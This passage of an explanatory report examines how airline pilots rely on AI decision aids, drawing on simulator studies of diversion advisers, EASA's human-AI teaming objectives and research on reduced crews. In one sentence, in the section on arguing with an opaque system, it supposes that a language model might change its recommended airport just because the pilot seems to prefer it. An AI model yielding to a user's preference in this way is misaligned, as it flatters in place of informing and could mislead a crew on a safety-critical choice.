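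Wood objects that an explanation is of little use unless the person already trusts the system that gives it. A system that explains everything will sometimes give a wrong or misleading explanation, which may damage trust more than giving none. Wood also worries that explanations could create a false sense of security and make people less likely to sense that something is wrong.

### Trust based on certification and track record

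Pilots already trust many systems because a regulator has approved them and they have worked well for years. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues call a similar idea contractual trust, the belief that a system will do what its makers have promised, even in uncertain conditions. Miller and colleagues expect certification to increase trust in AI. They cite a 2011 analysis of earlier studies, which found that a system's reliability and performance affected trust more than characteristics of the person or situation.

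This kind of trust has the advantage of not depending on how persuasive the system is, and it takes no time during the flight. If an adviser had proved much more accurate than pilots in a certain kind of case, following it without knowing the reasons could be the sensible choice, as it is with collision avoidance commands.

A pilot cannot tell from an overall accuracy figure which recommendations to reject, and knowing the figure may not lead people to follow the system more appropriately. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that analogies could make a system's stated accuracy easier to understand without necessarily improving reliance or team performance. They suggest that people under-relied on the system because they overestimated their own ability. Experienced captains might make the same mistake, although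 they are also more likely to know something the system does not take into account. An adviser's long and excellent record creates the opposite risk, because it gives pilots a reason to stop checking the recommendations.

### Trust based on familiarity

Wood proposes that people get to know one system well, much as a military dog handler knows a dog, an approach he calls humans-as-handlers. Handlers would take part in the system's training, learn what data it uses and try to trick or break it. They would then work with it in the field and stay involved when technicians repaired or retrained it. By the time they had to rely on the system, they would have seen many of its failures and have a sense of what conditions cause them.

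Wood wrote the proposal mainly for military use, and he points out where the comparison with dogs fails. A dog's mistake usually concerns a particular situation, while an AI's may be a sign of a wider fault that networked systems can spread to many machines. Handlers may also become too attached. He cites reports of a soldier in tears over a broken bomb disposal robot, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine gun fire to retrieve one. Even a good handler can't be sure how a system will behave in a new environment.

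Airlines would find the full proposal hard to carry out. They could involve a few pilots in developing an adviser, but not thousands. Familiarity could also make pilots complacent if over-reliance grows with use, as Zhang and Reicherts found. Seeing an adviser fail may do little to help a pilot predict its next failure if its errors are as scattered as those in Kelly and colleagues' test.

A more modest version would combine written information with practice. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in a study of 60 people from a university, all current or former video game players. In a simulated surveillance mission, each participant flew one aircraft while an AI teammate flew another. The pair had to identify targets and the weapons some of them carried, which meant flying within range of those weapons. The AI's aircraft could take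 more damage than the participant's.

Before the mission, 20 participants read a six-page model card, which described how the teammate worked and its strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 flew a practice round with it, and the rest learned only how to give it commands. The average scores were almost the same, at 1,287, 1,295 and 1,275 points, but the groups behaved differently. Those who had read the card were quickest to send the sturdier aircraft towards the weapons. Many then stuck to this cautious plan and missed the chance of a higher score, and eight said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. Those who had practised were more willing to let the teammate act on its own, but understood less about how it made decisions.

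Seven participants controlled the teammate so closely that they neglected their own aircraft. This is a form of under-reliance, and a busy crew could not safely work this way. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured training and free experimentation.

The study supports teaching pilots about an adviser in more than one way, but it did not test whether this helps them reject bad advice. The teammate in the study followed human-written rules, so its model card could describe how it chose its targets, but most participants found its formulas too complicated to use during the game. A card for a deep network could list its test conditions and known failures, but it could not explain in comparable detail how the network ranks airports.

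Airlines could add simulator sessions in which crews experience some of the adviser's failures. If the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, 20 ordinary cases would contain only one error on average, so instructors would have to include more. But if they included too many, pilots might think the adviser is worse than it is and start rejecting good advice.

Nobody yet knows how these effects would balance out over months or years of airline flying. The German research project HARMONY is trying to model how trust, workload and performance influence one another over time. Existing models rarely capture such long-term effects, according to *Using System-dynamic Models for investigating Human-AI Teaming in the Flight Deck*, which describes the project. The researchers plan to test their model with trained pilots in realistic flight simulators.

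## Recommending an airport or supporting the pilot's own reasoning

Airlines can train crews to question an adviser's recommendations, but developers can also change what the adviser tells them. A diversion adviser can name an airport for the crew to check, or it can just point out wet runways and low fuel and let the crew work out where to land. Researchers in Munich have studied both designs with professional pilots, and their results suggest that over-reliance depends partly on when a recommendation appears, as well as on whether pilots can follow its logic.

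### Backward and forward reasoning

Suppose the adviser puts Airport B at the top of its list. The captain looks for reasons to reject B, finds that the runway is long enough and the weather acceptable, and goes there. This is backward reasoning, from a recommendation to the facts. It is often good enough, but the captain may never ask which other airports are worth considering, or whether something important is missing from the display.

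In forward reasoning, the captain starts with the facts, identifies the possible airports and compares them. B may still rank first. An adviser can help with this too, by gathering the facts and marking the ones that matter.

In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, a doctoral thesis that connects the Munich studies, Zhang (2025) argues that people given a recommendation still have to make the decision and must also review an answer they had no part in producing. An adviser that appears to do less than one that recommends an answer might therefore save just as much work.

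### FOR-DEC, step by step

FOR-DEC, the decision procedure that many airlines teach, leads crews through forward reasoning. Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378, from Crete to Hanover, shows why this can matter. After take-off the landing gear did not fully retract, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. Zhang, Storath and colleagues recount in *Resilience Through Appropriation* that the captain tried to reach Vienna instead of landing at nearby Zagreb, probably because Vienna was better for the airline. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway.

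A crew using FOR-DEC in that situation would go through these steps:

- Facts: The gear is stuck and fuel consumption is high. How far can the aircraft fly at this rate?
- Options: Zagreb, Vienna and any other airport within reach.
- Risks and benefits: Vienna suits the airline better, but Zagreb leaves more fuel in reserve.
- The dash: The crew pauses before committing, which gives both pilots a chance to notice anything they have missed.
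- Decision: They choose an airport.
- Execution: They divide up the work, such as entering the new route and informing air traffic control.
- Check: They compare the remaining fuel with the plan. If it is falling too fast, they go back to the facts while a nearer airport is still within reach.

An adviser that recommends an airport gives the crew an answer to the decision step before they have completed the earlier steps. A warning that the aircraft will be low on fuel at Vienna helps with those earlier steps and leaves the decision to the crew.

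Pilots told the Munich researchers that in urgent cases, when there isn't time for the full procedure, they mostly check whether the first available option will work. This resembles what psychologists call recognition-primed decision-making, in which an expert recognises one suitable option, imagines carrying it out and looks for another only after finding a flaw. It is still forward reasoning, because the option comes from the pilot's own reading of the situation. In an emergency, a recommendation can easily take the place of that first option, which may be why it can have so much influence.

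### What pilots wanted from an adviser

The Munich group began in 2021 by interviewing four pilots. According to Zhang, their main concern was that an AI would fail to cope with unusual situations, in which pilots sometimes have to depart from normal procedures. They were less concerned about the AI being a black box.

In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), three pilots saw two mock-ups of a diversion adviser. Global Suggestions ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set. Local Hints ran throughout the flight and marked possible problems at nearby airports, without ranking the airports by suitability. The interviewers asked the pilots what they would do if the best-looking airport lay in a no-fly zone that the system had no data on.

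The pilots rejected the idea of using such a system. They wanted what the researchers call "guaranteed trustworthiness" and refused to judge the adviser's reliability during an emergency. One said that if he had to doubt the adviser, "I wouldn't use it at all", because it would occupy him more than making the decision himself. Yet the two airline pilots also stressed that they never trust anything blindly.

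The researchers later extended the interviews to eight pilots, apparently including the first three, and published the results in 2023. The same tension appeared. Seven said they would only use a system they could rely on, but six would double-check its output and five would make their own decision before consulting it.

No developer can guarantee that a deep network will always be right, so nobody can meet the pilots' demand literally. But their answers are more consistent than they seem, because a pilot who has already chosen an airport can benefit from the adviser without estimating its reliability. If the adviser's output supports the choice, the pilot carries on, and if it conflicts, the pilot has a reason to look again. Zhang and colleagues call this appropriation, meaning that pilots want to fit the system into their own reasoning instead of supervising it.

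The first three pilots seemed to prefer the hints. In the larger group, two pilots preferred the hints and five preferred the ranking, mostly because it made good options easier to see and its display was less cluttered. Five would have liked a combination. However, they had only watched demonstrations over a video call and could not try either design in flight.

### Thirty-two pilots and four versions

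For the 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and the median experience was 2,500 flight hours. They flew an Airbus A320 in a desktop simulator, with the adviser on a tablet beside it. Each pilot flew alone and used one of four versions of the adviser, with eight pilots per version.

| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
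|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not available | A table and map of nearby airports |
| Recommendations | Not available | The same information, with up to three recommended airports |
| Continuous support | The table and map, with possible problems in yellow or red | The same, with hints adjusted to the emergency |
| Both | Hints, as in continuous support | Recommendations |

The adjustment matters because the same figure can be harmless in one situation and critical in another. For example, the system might not mark a 16-knot crosswind in normal flight but would mark it after an engine failure.

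Every pilot flew the same three scenarios, which the researchers had refined with four other pilots. In the first, an engine failed as the aircraft climbed out of Geneva towards London. The system's top choice was Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good option meant to establish trust. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose it.

In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea on a flight from Tenerife to Munich. The system favoured Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this choice, because the four pilots who had helped with the scenarios wanted to stay in Europe. But Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal, and 31 pilots chose it. These included seven of the eight with no AI, so the scenario provides little evidence about over-reliance.

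In the third scenario, which contained the trap, a power cut closed Hamburg airport when the aircraft, flying from Sharm El Sheikh, was about an hour away. The system had no traffic data and recommended Hanover, Hamburg's usual alternate, but much of the other traffic bound for Hamburg would also go there. One of the pilots interviewed earlier had faced this situation and avoided Hanover for that reason. If a pilot thought to ask about traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was already running out of capacity.

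### How many pilots overlooked the traffic

| | No AI | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Risk relative to no AI | – | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 0.92 to 39.18 | 0.56 to 28.40 | 0.39 to 23.07 |
| p-value (one-sided) | – | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

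Zhang and colleagues counted the first row as over-reliance. Across the no-AI and recommendation groups, seven pilots overlooked the traffic. The p-value of 0.02 means that if chance alone had divided those seven between the two groups, six or more would have been in the recommendation group only about 2% of the time. Recommendations therefore probably made pilots more likely to overlook the traffic, but the confidence interval is wide, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A standard correction for running three such tests would raise the p-value to about 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

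Whether continuous support is safer than recommendations is less clear. The researchers compared each AI version only with no AI. Applying the same test to six of eight against four of eight gives a p-value of about 0.30, and six of eight against three of eight gives about 0.16, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The last row of the table makes continuous support alone look even weaker. Only three of the pilots who had it gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover, one more than in the recommendation group. The fourth preferred Berlin for other reasons. Pilots who had both forms of support thought of traffic as often as those with no AI.

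The pilots' comments while deciding fit the idea of forward reasoning better than these small counts do. Three pilots in the recommendation group set the recommendations aside and thought for themselves. Only two pilots in that group considered traffic, and both were among these three. They may simply have been more thorough, since nobody assigned them to ignore the recommendations.

Hints can also bias a pilot's choice of airport, even when the display doesn't recommend one. Some runways, including Berlin's, were slightly wet, and the system marked their braking conditions in red. Pilots with no AI hardly commented on the wet runways. Many of those with an AI version found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the conditions harmless, and one in the continuous support group said the red marking was why he had looked at Hanover.

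### Recommendations did not save the most time

The researchers timed pilots from the moment they opened the adviser, or switched it to emergency mode, until they announced an airport.

| Scenario | Overall difference between versions | Main differences between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | F(3, 28) = 5.15, p = 0.006 | Compared with no AI: recommendations 85 seconds faster (p = 0.066), continuous support 99 seconds (p = 0.025), both 119 seconds (p = 0.006) |
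| Heart attack | F(3, 28) = 2.66, p = 0.067 | Both were 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone (p = 0.073) |
| Airport closure | F(3, 28) = 0.54, p = 0.66 | None |

F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation among pilots within each group, so a larger value is stronger evidence that the version mattered.

Pilots were no faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support, and on average they were slightly slower in the first two scenarios. Those who had not prepared had to check the recommendation before they could accept it. In the heart attack scenario, many pilots with both forms of support had already thought of Casablanca, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

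This seems to have saved 82 seconds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. Zhang and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.1 as significant, which is more lenient than usual. The measured time also excludes any attention pilots gave to the hints beforehand. That is reasonable for an emergency, when seconds matter more than in cruise, but the result doesn't show that continuous support reduces work over a whole flight.

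### When an emergency interrupts the preparation

Continuous support worked best when the emergency resembled what pilots had prepared for. During the flight from Tenerife, they could decide in advance where to go if they had to land quickly, and the heart attack required a quick landing.

The other two scenarios disrupted this. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine. By then the aircraft had moved on, and they had to work out the situation again. Before Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an urgent landing. They now needed a suitable airport near their destination and had plenty of time to find one. After such interruptions, pilots tended to resort to backward reasoning.

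This is a serious weakness, because a technical failure often demands the crew's attention before they can think about where to land. Two pilots might cope better if one could monitor the airports while the other flew, although both may be busy after an engine failure. The experiment could not test this because its pilots flew alone. A developer might also try to help the pilot catch up after an interruption by showing what has changed since the pilot last looked, and withholding recommendations until the pilot has seen the changes.

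### Why open criteria did not prevent the error

The adviser in the experiment used a points system rather than a neural network. It added up points for each criterion using weights that the researchers had set by hand, and took off more for missing a criterion than it added for exceeding one. Pilots could edit the criteria and see from the colours which ones an airport failed to meet. The researchers also told them beforehand that the AI ignored anything not in the table. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations still chose Hanover without considering traffic.

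The system was only partly transparent because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it used so many criteria that the exact cause of a recommendation was as hard to see as it would be with a deep network. But a pilot who followed every step of the calculation would not have found the error there, because the calculation did not include traffic. Even if the system had perfectly explained its preference for Hanover, with true reasons such as better weather, Hanover would still have been a poor choice.

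So the experiment isolates a problem that remains even when pilots can see how the system reached its recommendation. If the system has left out an important factor, the pilot has to think of it independently. A convincing explanation may make the pilot less likely to do so, because it draws attention to the factors the system did use.

Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. In the study by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 200 people used AI advice to guess professions from short biographies. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the advice only when the decisions were easy, and Zhang adds that they tended to increase it in the hardest cases. People who already had some idea of the answer could use the explanation to check the advice, while the others had little to compare it with.

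None of this shows that opacity is harmless. Every version displayed the same basic facts, and no group received an unexplained ranking from a deep network, so the experiment didn't measure how much worse pilots would do with one. A list of inputs also wouldn't show if a network that receives traffic data had learned to give it almost no weight.

The pilots' questions suggest what kind of transparency would be useful. Seventeen of the 32 wanted to know what the system took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. Only three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. Developers can answer many of the more common questions even for a black box, because they know what data they feed into it.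 The general notice before the flight was evidently not enough. A note beside the ranking that traffic was not included would have addressed the Hanover error directly, but the developers would have had to realise that traffic mattered.

Giving pilots control over the criteria had mixed effects. Some relaxed the criteria until the system recommended the airport they already favoured, then took this as confirmation. One pilot could not get the system to recommend his preferred airport and reconsidered his choice.

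Several pilots suggested that the adviser withhold its recommendation until they had decided for themselves. One compared this to a captain who avoids naming an airport first because the first officer might simply agree. Deciding first can reduce over-reliance, but users in earlier experiments disliked it, perhaps partly because they got no help while deciding. Continuous support could provide that help.

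Pilots were divided on recommendations in general, with 17 finding them helpful or wanting to add them and 11 rejecting them or finding them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the hints in principle. But 30 of the 32 considered the quick overview of information the most valuable part, which even the version with no AI provided.

### A rerouting assistant in three forms

The EU-funded HAIKU project tried a different compromise, in which pilots state a goal before the assistant suggests a route. Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, asked six airline pilots to evaluate a mock-up on a flight from Marseille to Munich in bad weather. The pilots could give priority to passenger comfort, airline profitability or their own "cognitive comfort". The assistant then proposed routes to suit, in three forms based on EASA's levels:

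- Decision support (Level 1B) offered three routes that all served the pilot's first priority.
- Cooperation (Level 2A) offered only one route when the threat was minor, and otherwise worked like decision support.
- Collaboration (Level 2B) offered two compromises. One spread the losses evenly across the other two priorities, and the other weighed those losses against the gain on the first.

Pilots rated decision support the most useful, followed by collaboration and then cooperation, although all three scored above 5 out of 10. The researchers had expected collaboration to do best and decision support worst. Pilots liked having several options, but the idea of cognitive comfort confused them, which suggests that stating a goal helps only if pilots understand how the assistant interprets it.

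Pilots decided quickly when the cooperative form offered a single route. Hentati and colleagues suspect that pilots may have accepted it simply because it was the only one offered, even if it was not the best for them. This resembles what happened with Hanover, but the trial did not measure whether fast acceptance led to worse decisions. The trial had six pilots and no statistical tests, so it can only indicate tendencies.

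The mock-up also treated every suggested route as safe, and showed safety as a grey bar fixed at 100%. This would be risky in real flights. If the assistant lacked a relevant fact, as the Munich adviser did, the full bar would discourage pilots from looking for it.

### FOR-DEC AI and its makers' claims

FOR-DEC AI, one of the finalists at EASA's Cologne conference in September 2026, is structured around the FOR-DEC procedure. In *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, an undated brochure for investors, Kairos Aeroespacial promises step-by-step guidance in emergencies and real-time analysis of operational data. The company calls the system the world's first of its kind and says it leads to better, faster and safer decisions, but the brochure contains no results from pilots.

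The company also says it validated the system in "our A350 Full Flight Simulator". In another of its undated brochures, it says Kairos Aeroespacial "is establishing" a training centre with one or two such simulators. Both statements could be true if the company wrote them at different times, but they don't show what it tested or with whom.

Following the steps of FOR-DEC does not guarantee forward reasoning. Software that prompted the crew for their options and then pointed out a missing one would support their thinking, but if it filled in the facts, options and risks itself, the crew would again be checking a finished answer, though a longer one. The brochure describes the decision step as "Select optimal response strategy", which leaves unclear who selects it. According to Ryan, the company says that the pilot remains the decision-maker, but the pilots who chose Hanover were also the decision-makers.

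### Pilot studies since the experiment

In a later study, DLR (2025) tested AIR-DA, a digital assistant that helps pilots with air traffic control instructions on the ground, decisions in cruise and preparations for landing. Pilots faced three flight situations, each once with the assistant and once without it. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an EU research summary, says the study aimed to assess the assistant's effect on situational awareness, workload and decision-making. Because each pilot experienced both conditions, differences between pilots affect the results less than in the Munich experiment. But the study compares flying with and without an assistant, rather than different forms of advice.

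The Brazilian study *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure* (De Morais, Cardoso and Villani, 2025) set out to compare how pilots, novices and a large language model choose between risky options. Its six scenarios combine abstract gambles with operational emergencies. The comparison can show where a model's choices under risk differ from those of experienced pilots, but not whether a crew would notice the difference in a recommendation.

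A direct replication of the Munich experiment would need many more pilots. If recommendations really led 75% of pilots to overlook the traffic, and adding continuous support reduced this to 37.5%, researchers would need roughly 30 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing crews of two would be better still, since a second pilot might think of the traffic at Hanover or agree with a captain who had already accepted the recommendation.

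## Who acts, who checks and who is responsible

A second pilot could stop a captain from diverting to Hanover, but only if they thought of the traffic, had time to mention it and were willing to contradict the captain. An AI adviser can support this cross-check by supplying facts that neither pilot has. It can also undermine the check if both pilots rely on the adviser they are supposed to be checking for their understanding of the situation.

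### What a cross-check needs

Above all, the person checking needs a second source of information. If a captain enters the wrong runway in the flight computer, a first officer who heard the controller name the runway can catch the mistake, but one who looks only at the flight computer may confirm it.

A first officer can miss many more errors when both pilots rely on the same faulty information. Suppose a captain makes 100 errors and the first officer catches 90% of them, so 10 get through. Now suppose that half of the errors come from a display that both pilots use, perhaps because its weather report is out of date, and that the first officer catches none of these 50. They all get through, along with 5 of the other 50. The total rises from 10 to 55, although the first officer is as careful as before.

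EASA's 2024 guidance calls it fundamental that both pilots use the same sources of data. This avoids confusion, but an error in the shared source reaches both pilots. A crew could work from one source and confirm the most important fact elsewhere, for example by asking the controller for the latest wind. With an opaque adviser, though, the pilots don't know which fact mattered most to the recommendation, so they don't know which one to confirm.

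Checking also takes time. A crew can check a single reason, such as a wet runway, with one radio call. If a ranking comes without reasons, they have to compare the airports themselves to check it, and a crew short of time will probably skip this.

The person checking must also have the authority to object, which takes a reason the captain can verify as well as permission to speak. For example, the captain can check a first officer's claim that the runway at B has dried. But a first officer who says only that the ranking looks wrong is offering a hunch against a system that did well in 99% of its tests. An opaque adviser that agrees with the captain could therefore make it even harder for a junior pilot to object.

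### An aircraft that taxis itself

Boeing has been researching an experimental system that drives an airliner between the gate and the runway, and has worked with EASA on how EASA's guidance would apply to it. The system listens to ground control's taxi clearance, reads it back over the radio and plans a route. Once the pilots approve the route, it controls the thrust, steering and brakes. It detects obstacles with a laser scanner, then stops, follows them or goes around them. The pilot who would normally steer monitors the system instead.

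| Task | Who acts | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the clearance and reading it back | System | The controller and the pilots, who can correct it |
| Planning the route | System | The pilots, who must approve it |
| Driving and avoiding obstacles | System | The pilots, who can take over |
| Supplying the airport map | Airline | The pilots, who make sure it is current |
| Deciding whether conditions suit the system | Pilots | The two pilots, by checking each other |

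The pilots have to know the clearance, the route and what the system is about to do. They can ask for explanations, and the design calls for the system to show its goals, constraints and picture of the surroundings in real time. If they disagree with it, they can change the route, take over or switch it off. The aircraft stops before any holding point, such as the edge of a runway, unless the clearance allows it to continue.

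Opacity is less of a problem here than in a diversion, because the pilots can look out of the window. If the aircraft brakes on an empty taxiway, they can see that it is empty without knowing why a network reported an obstacle. But they may have little time to react. At 30 knots, the usual maximum for taxiing, an aircraft covers about 15 metres per second. If a pilot takes three seconds to notice an obstacle the network missed and brake, the aircraft will roll 46 metres before it starts to slow down.

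The radio offers less protection. Suppose the controller tells the aircraft to stop before a runway, but the system interprets this as permission to cross. The controller may catch the error when the system reads the instruction back. If the controller misses it and the pilots check the planned route only against the system's version of the clearance, the two will match and the aircraft will cross the runway. Pilots who listened to the controller themselves are more likely to notice the error.

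The system reads back clearances without asking the pilots first. EASA acknowledges that this leaves the pilots with only partial authority, as at Level 2B. It still classes the system as Level 2A, where the division of tasks is fixed in advance, because the system otherwise fits that level. EASA reasons that a few higher-level features should not move a system up a level. This is hard to reconcile with its advice to assume the higher level when in doubt. The classification also affects which objectives apply, because EASA wrote those on shared awareness and argument for Level 2B.

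### Proxima, an imaginary co-pilot

EASA had found no compelling Level 2 example outside research, so it invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for a large airliner with one pilot. In EASA's scenario, the autopilot fails during the descent towards Frankfurt, and the pilot decides to fly the rest of the approach by hand.

Proxima can lower the landing gear, enter changes in the flight computer, handle the radio and manage the failure. It also monitors the pilot through cameras and sensors, which could measure eye movements, grip strength, sweat and brain activity. The air traffic controller works as usual but also tells the pilot about any sign that Proxima isn't working properly.

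The pilot of this aircraft has more to keep track of than the pilots of Boeing's taxiing aircraft, because tasks can change hands during the approach. The pilot needs to know who is handling the radio, what Proxima has already changed and what information it is using. Finding this out takes attention, which is scarce after an autopilot failure.

If the pilot and Proxima disagree, EASA expects the pilot to be able to override it. This would work well enough if Proxima set a wrong radio frequency. Overriding is harder if Proxima has already lowered the gear and the aircraft is slowing down, because the pilot has to notice the change and respond while flying by hand.

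A right to override doesn't resolve a disagreement about whether the pilot is fit to fly. Suppose Proxima's sensors indicate that the pilot is confused, but the pilot insists everything is fine. An impaired pilot who can always override the system can reject the only help on board, but if the system can override the pilot, it could take control away from a healthy one because of a faulty sensor.

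A human first officer might face the same dilemma, but could ask questions and judge the answers. The FAA also advises human crews to consider taking over after two unanswered challenges. Engineers could give Proxima a similar rule, but they would have to decide what counts as an adequate answer, and pilots would have to know that standard before the flight.

### EASA's objectives for shared awareness and argument

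EASA's first six objectives for human-AI teaming describe how a system like Proxima should work with a pilot. The examples in the table are illustrative and based on the Frankfurt approach.

| Objective | What the system should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HF-01 | Build its own representation of the situation, including the state of the pilot | Combine data on the failed autopilot, the weather and the pilot's workload |
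| HF-02 | Reinforce the pilot's awareness with relevant information | Point out a change in the wind |
| HF-03 | Support a shared picture and change its own at the pilot's request | Accept the pilot's correction about which runway is in use |
| HF-04 | Ask the pilot to cross-check a decision when procedures require it | Request confirmation before lowering the gear |
| HF-05 | In complex but normal situations, identify a poor plan and argue for a better one, but act on the pilot's rejection | Before the failure, suggest an earlier descent and compare the workload |
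| HF-06 | In complex abnormal situations, give the problem, its cause, a solution and the consequences, and act on the pilot's arguments | After the failure, say what no longer works and what the pilot must now do by hand |

HF-04 resembles the rule that a second person must confirm certain actions. EASA notes that this rule reduces errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing. It therefore wants requests for confirmation to come early enough for the pilot to intervene, and through a channel the pilot isn't already using, such as a visual message while the pilot is listening to the radio.

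HF-03 and HF-05 can conflict. If a pilot wrongly tells the system that a runway is dry, HF-03 suggests that the system should update its information to match. But it would then lose what it needs to recognise that the pilot's plan is poor, which HF-05 requires it to do. A better design would record the pilot's belief next to the latest runway report and point out the difference. EASA seems to intend something similar for Proxima, which should identify mismatches between its own information and what the pilot can see.

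Arguing over a recommendation is even harder when the system is opaque. Suppose it recommends Airport A because the runway at B is wet, and the pilot replies that the runway has dried. If the wet runway decided the ranking, the system should now reconsider B. If it still recommends A but gives a new reason, such as crosswind, the pilot can't tell whether crosswind affected the original ranking or a separate explanation method has found another plausible reason. A language model might instead switch to B just because the pilot seems to prefer it.

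EASA also wants the system to detect when its output is inappropriate or its data are unreliable. A deep network may give no sign of this, as Airport C showed, and a separate monitor would catch only some cases.

### What research on smaller crews found

EU rules require two pilots on airliners. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would be alone from take-off to landing.

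In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, written for EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody could yet demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) were as safe as flying with two pilots. The project drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The main concerns were cross-checking, detecting an incapacitated pilot, and sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, which can last up to 35 minutes.

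In one simulated scenario, a lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the error only after the other pilot returned and the two went through the FOR-DEC decision-making procedure together. This is a single incident, but it suggests that a second pilot is valuable partly for helping to rebuild the decision from the facts, which an AI system can't do just by giving a different answer.

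The result does not prove that such flights would be unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use, and EASA says its own, similar conclusion is based on current cockpit design.

In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) looked at flights with one pilot throughout. Because that pilot could become incapacitated, the aircraft would need to be able to fly and land almost entirely by itself. The pilot would mainly monitor it and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. The pilot would then have to judge an opaque system's advice in the situations for which its developers had the least test data.

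An AI co-pilot could still replace some cross-checks. If a pilot enters 11,000 feet after being cleared to 10,000, software can compare the two numbers, and nobody needs the mismatch explained. There is no such reference answer for choosing a diversion airport. The researchers warn that pilots who check their own decisions can repeat the same error. An adviser that recommends an airport and then checks the pilot's choice against its own ranking can also repeat its error.

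A pilot on the ground could provide a more independent check by radio or data link. But the link might fail or be attacked, and a ground pilot monitoring several uneventful flights may struggle when one suddenly needs help.

*Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* (Pechlivanis, Ziakkas et al., 2026) describes the underlying change in moving to a single pilot as the loss of social redundancy. Two pilots notice when each other's performance slips and help each other stay calm, and software does not necessarily do either. The paper recommends simulator training in which the AI gives late, incomplete or conflicting advice. This would teach pilots to handle disagreements with the AI, but a lone pilot would still have no other person to help settle them.

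EASA now wants to introduce "smart cockpit" technology with two pilots on board before it considers smaller crews. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reported that the agency had moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. Manufacturers are already working on the technology that EASA found missing, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

Starting with two pilots is sensible, but airlines will have to count the errors that the second pilot catches. If they count only accidents and serious incidents, the technology will look safer than it would be with one pilot.

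### The conditions set by pilots' associations

In their 2025 joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, say that an AI system should present options and "never a fixed outcome". It should show how it selected the options and how confident it is in each. The pilot decides which option to take, if any, and starts any action. Pilots must also be able to override automation that acts on an AI system's output.

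The associations reject black-box AI for safety-critical uses and want regulators to hold AI to the same standard as other aircraft systems. They also object to promoting trust in AI for its own sake. They think that trust should come from transparency, certification and training, and that pilots should challenge a system's output when necessary.

Their strongest argument is that as long as pilots have to answer for the result, they must have the control, understanding and authority to match. If an adviser leaves the final decision to the pilot but doesn't show the basis for its advice, the pilot has the authority without the understanding.

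But offering options is not enough to protect a pilot's judgement. The Munich adviser offered up to three airports and showed its criteria, yet most pilots who received only recommendations still overlooked the traffic at Hanover. A list of options can omit the same fact as a single recommendation, and confidence figures could make the list look more complete than it is.

Some of the conditions are also stricter than they may appear. Boeing's taxiing system would fail one because it reads back clearances without a pilot starting the action. A ban on fixed outcomes would exclude an AI version of a collision avoidance command, which pilots follow without knowing the reasons.

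Pilots' unions want to protect jobs as well as passengers. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. Manufacturers and airlines have financial interests too, so it makes more sense to judge each side's evidence than its motives.

### Reasons to give AI more authority

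The case for giving AI more authority is strongest when the pilot cannot act. Rutten and colleagues cite US accident data from 1980 to 1989 that include 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights, which led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. In 51 cases on scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed the aircraft safely. Some small aircraft can now land themselves after a passenger presses a button, and requiring the pilot's approval would make little sense when the pilot is unconscious.

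Detecting a pilot's incapacitation is harder than responding to it. Rutten and colleagues report that in one simulation study, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. An aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute would lose 1,050 feet in that time, so an automatic system would have to react much faster near the ground.

But a fast detector may also raise false alarms. Sudden, complete incapacitation is very rare, probably less than one case per million flight hours. A detector that caught every case but raised one false alarm per 100,000 hours would therefore raise more than ten false alarms for every real case. Subtler problems, including severe fatigue, seem far more common. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing them in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. A detector for these would have more real cases to find, but would find them harder to distinguish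 from normal behaviour.

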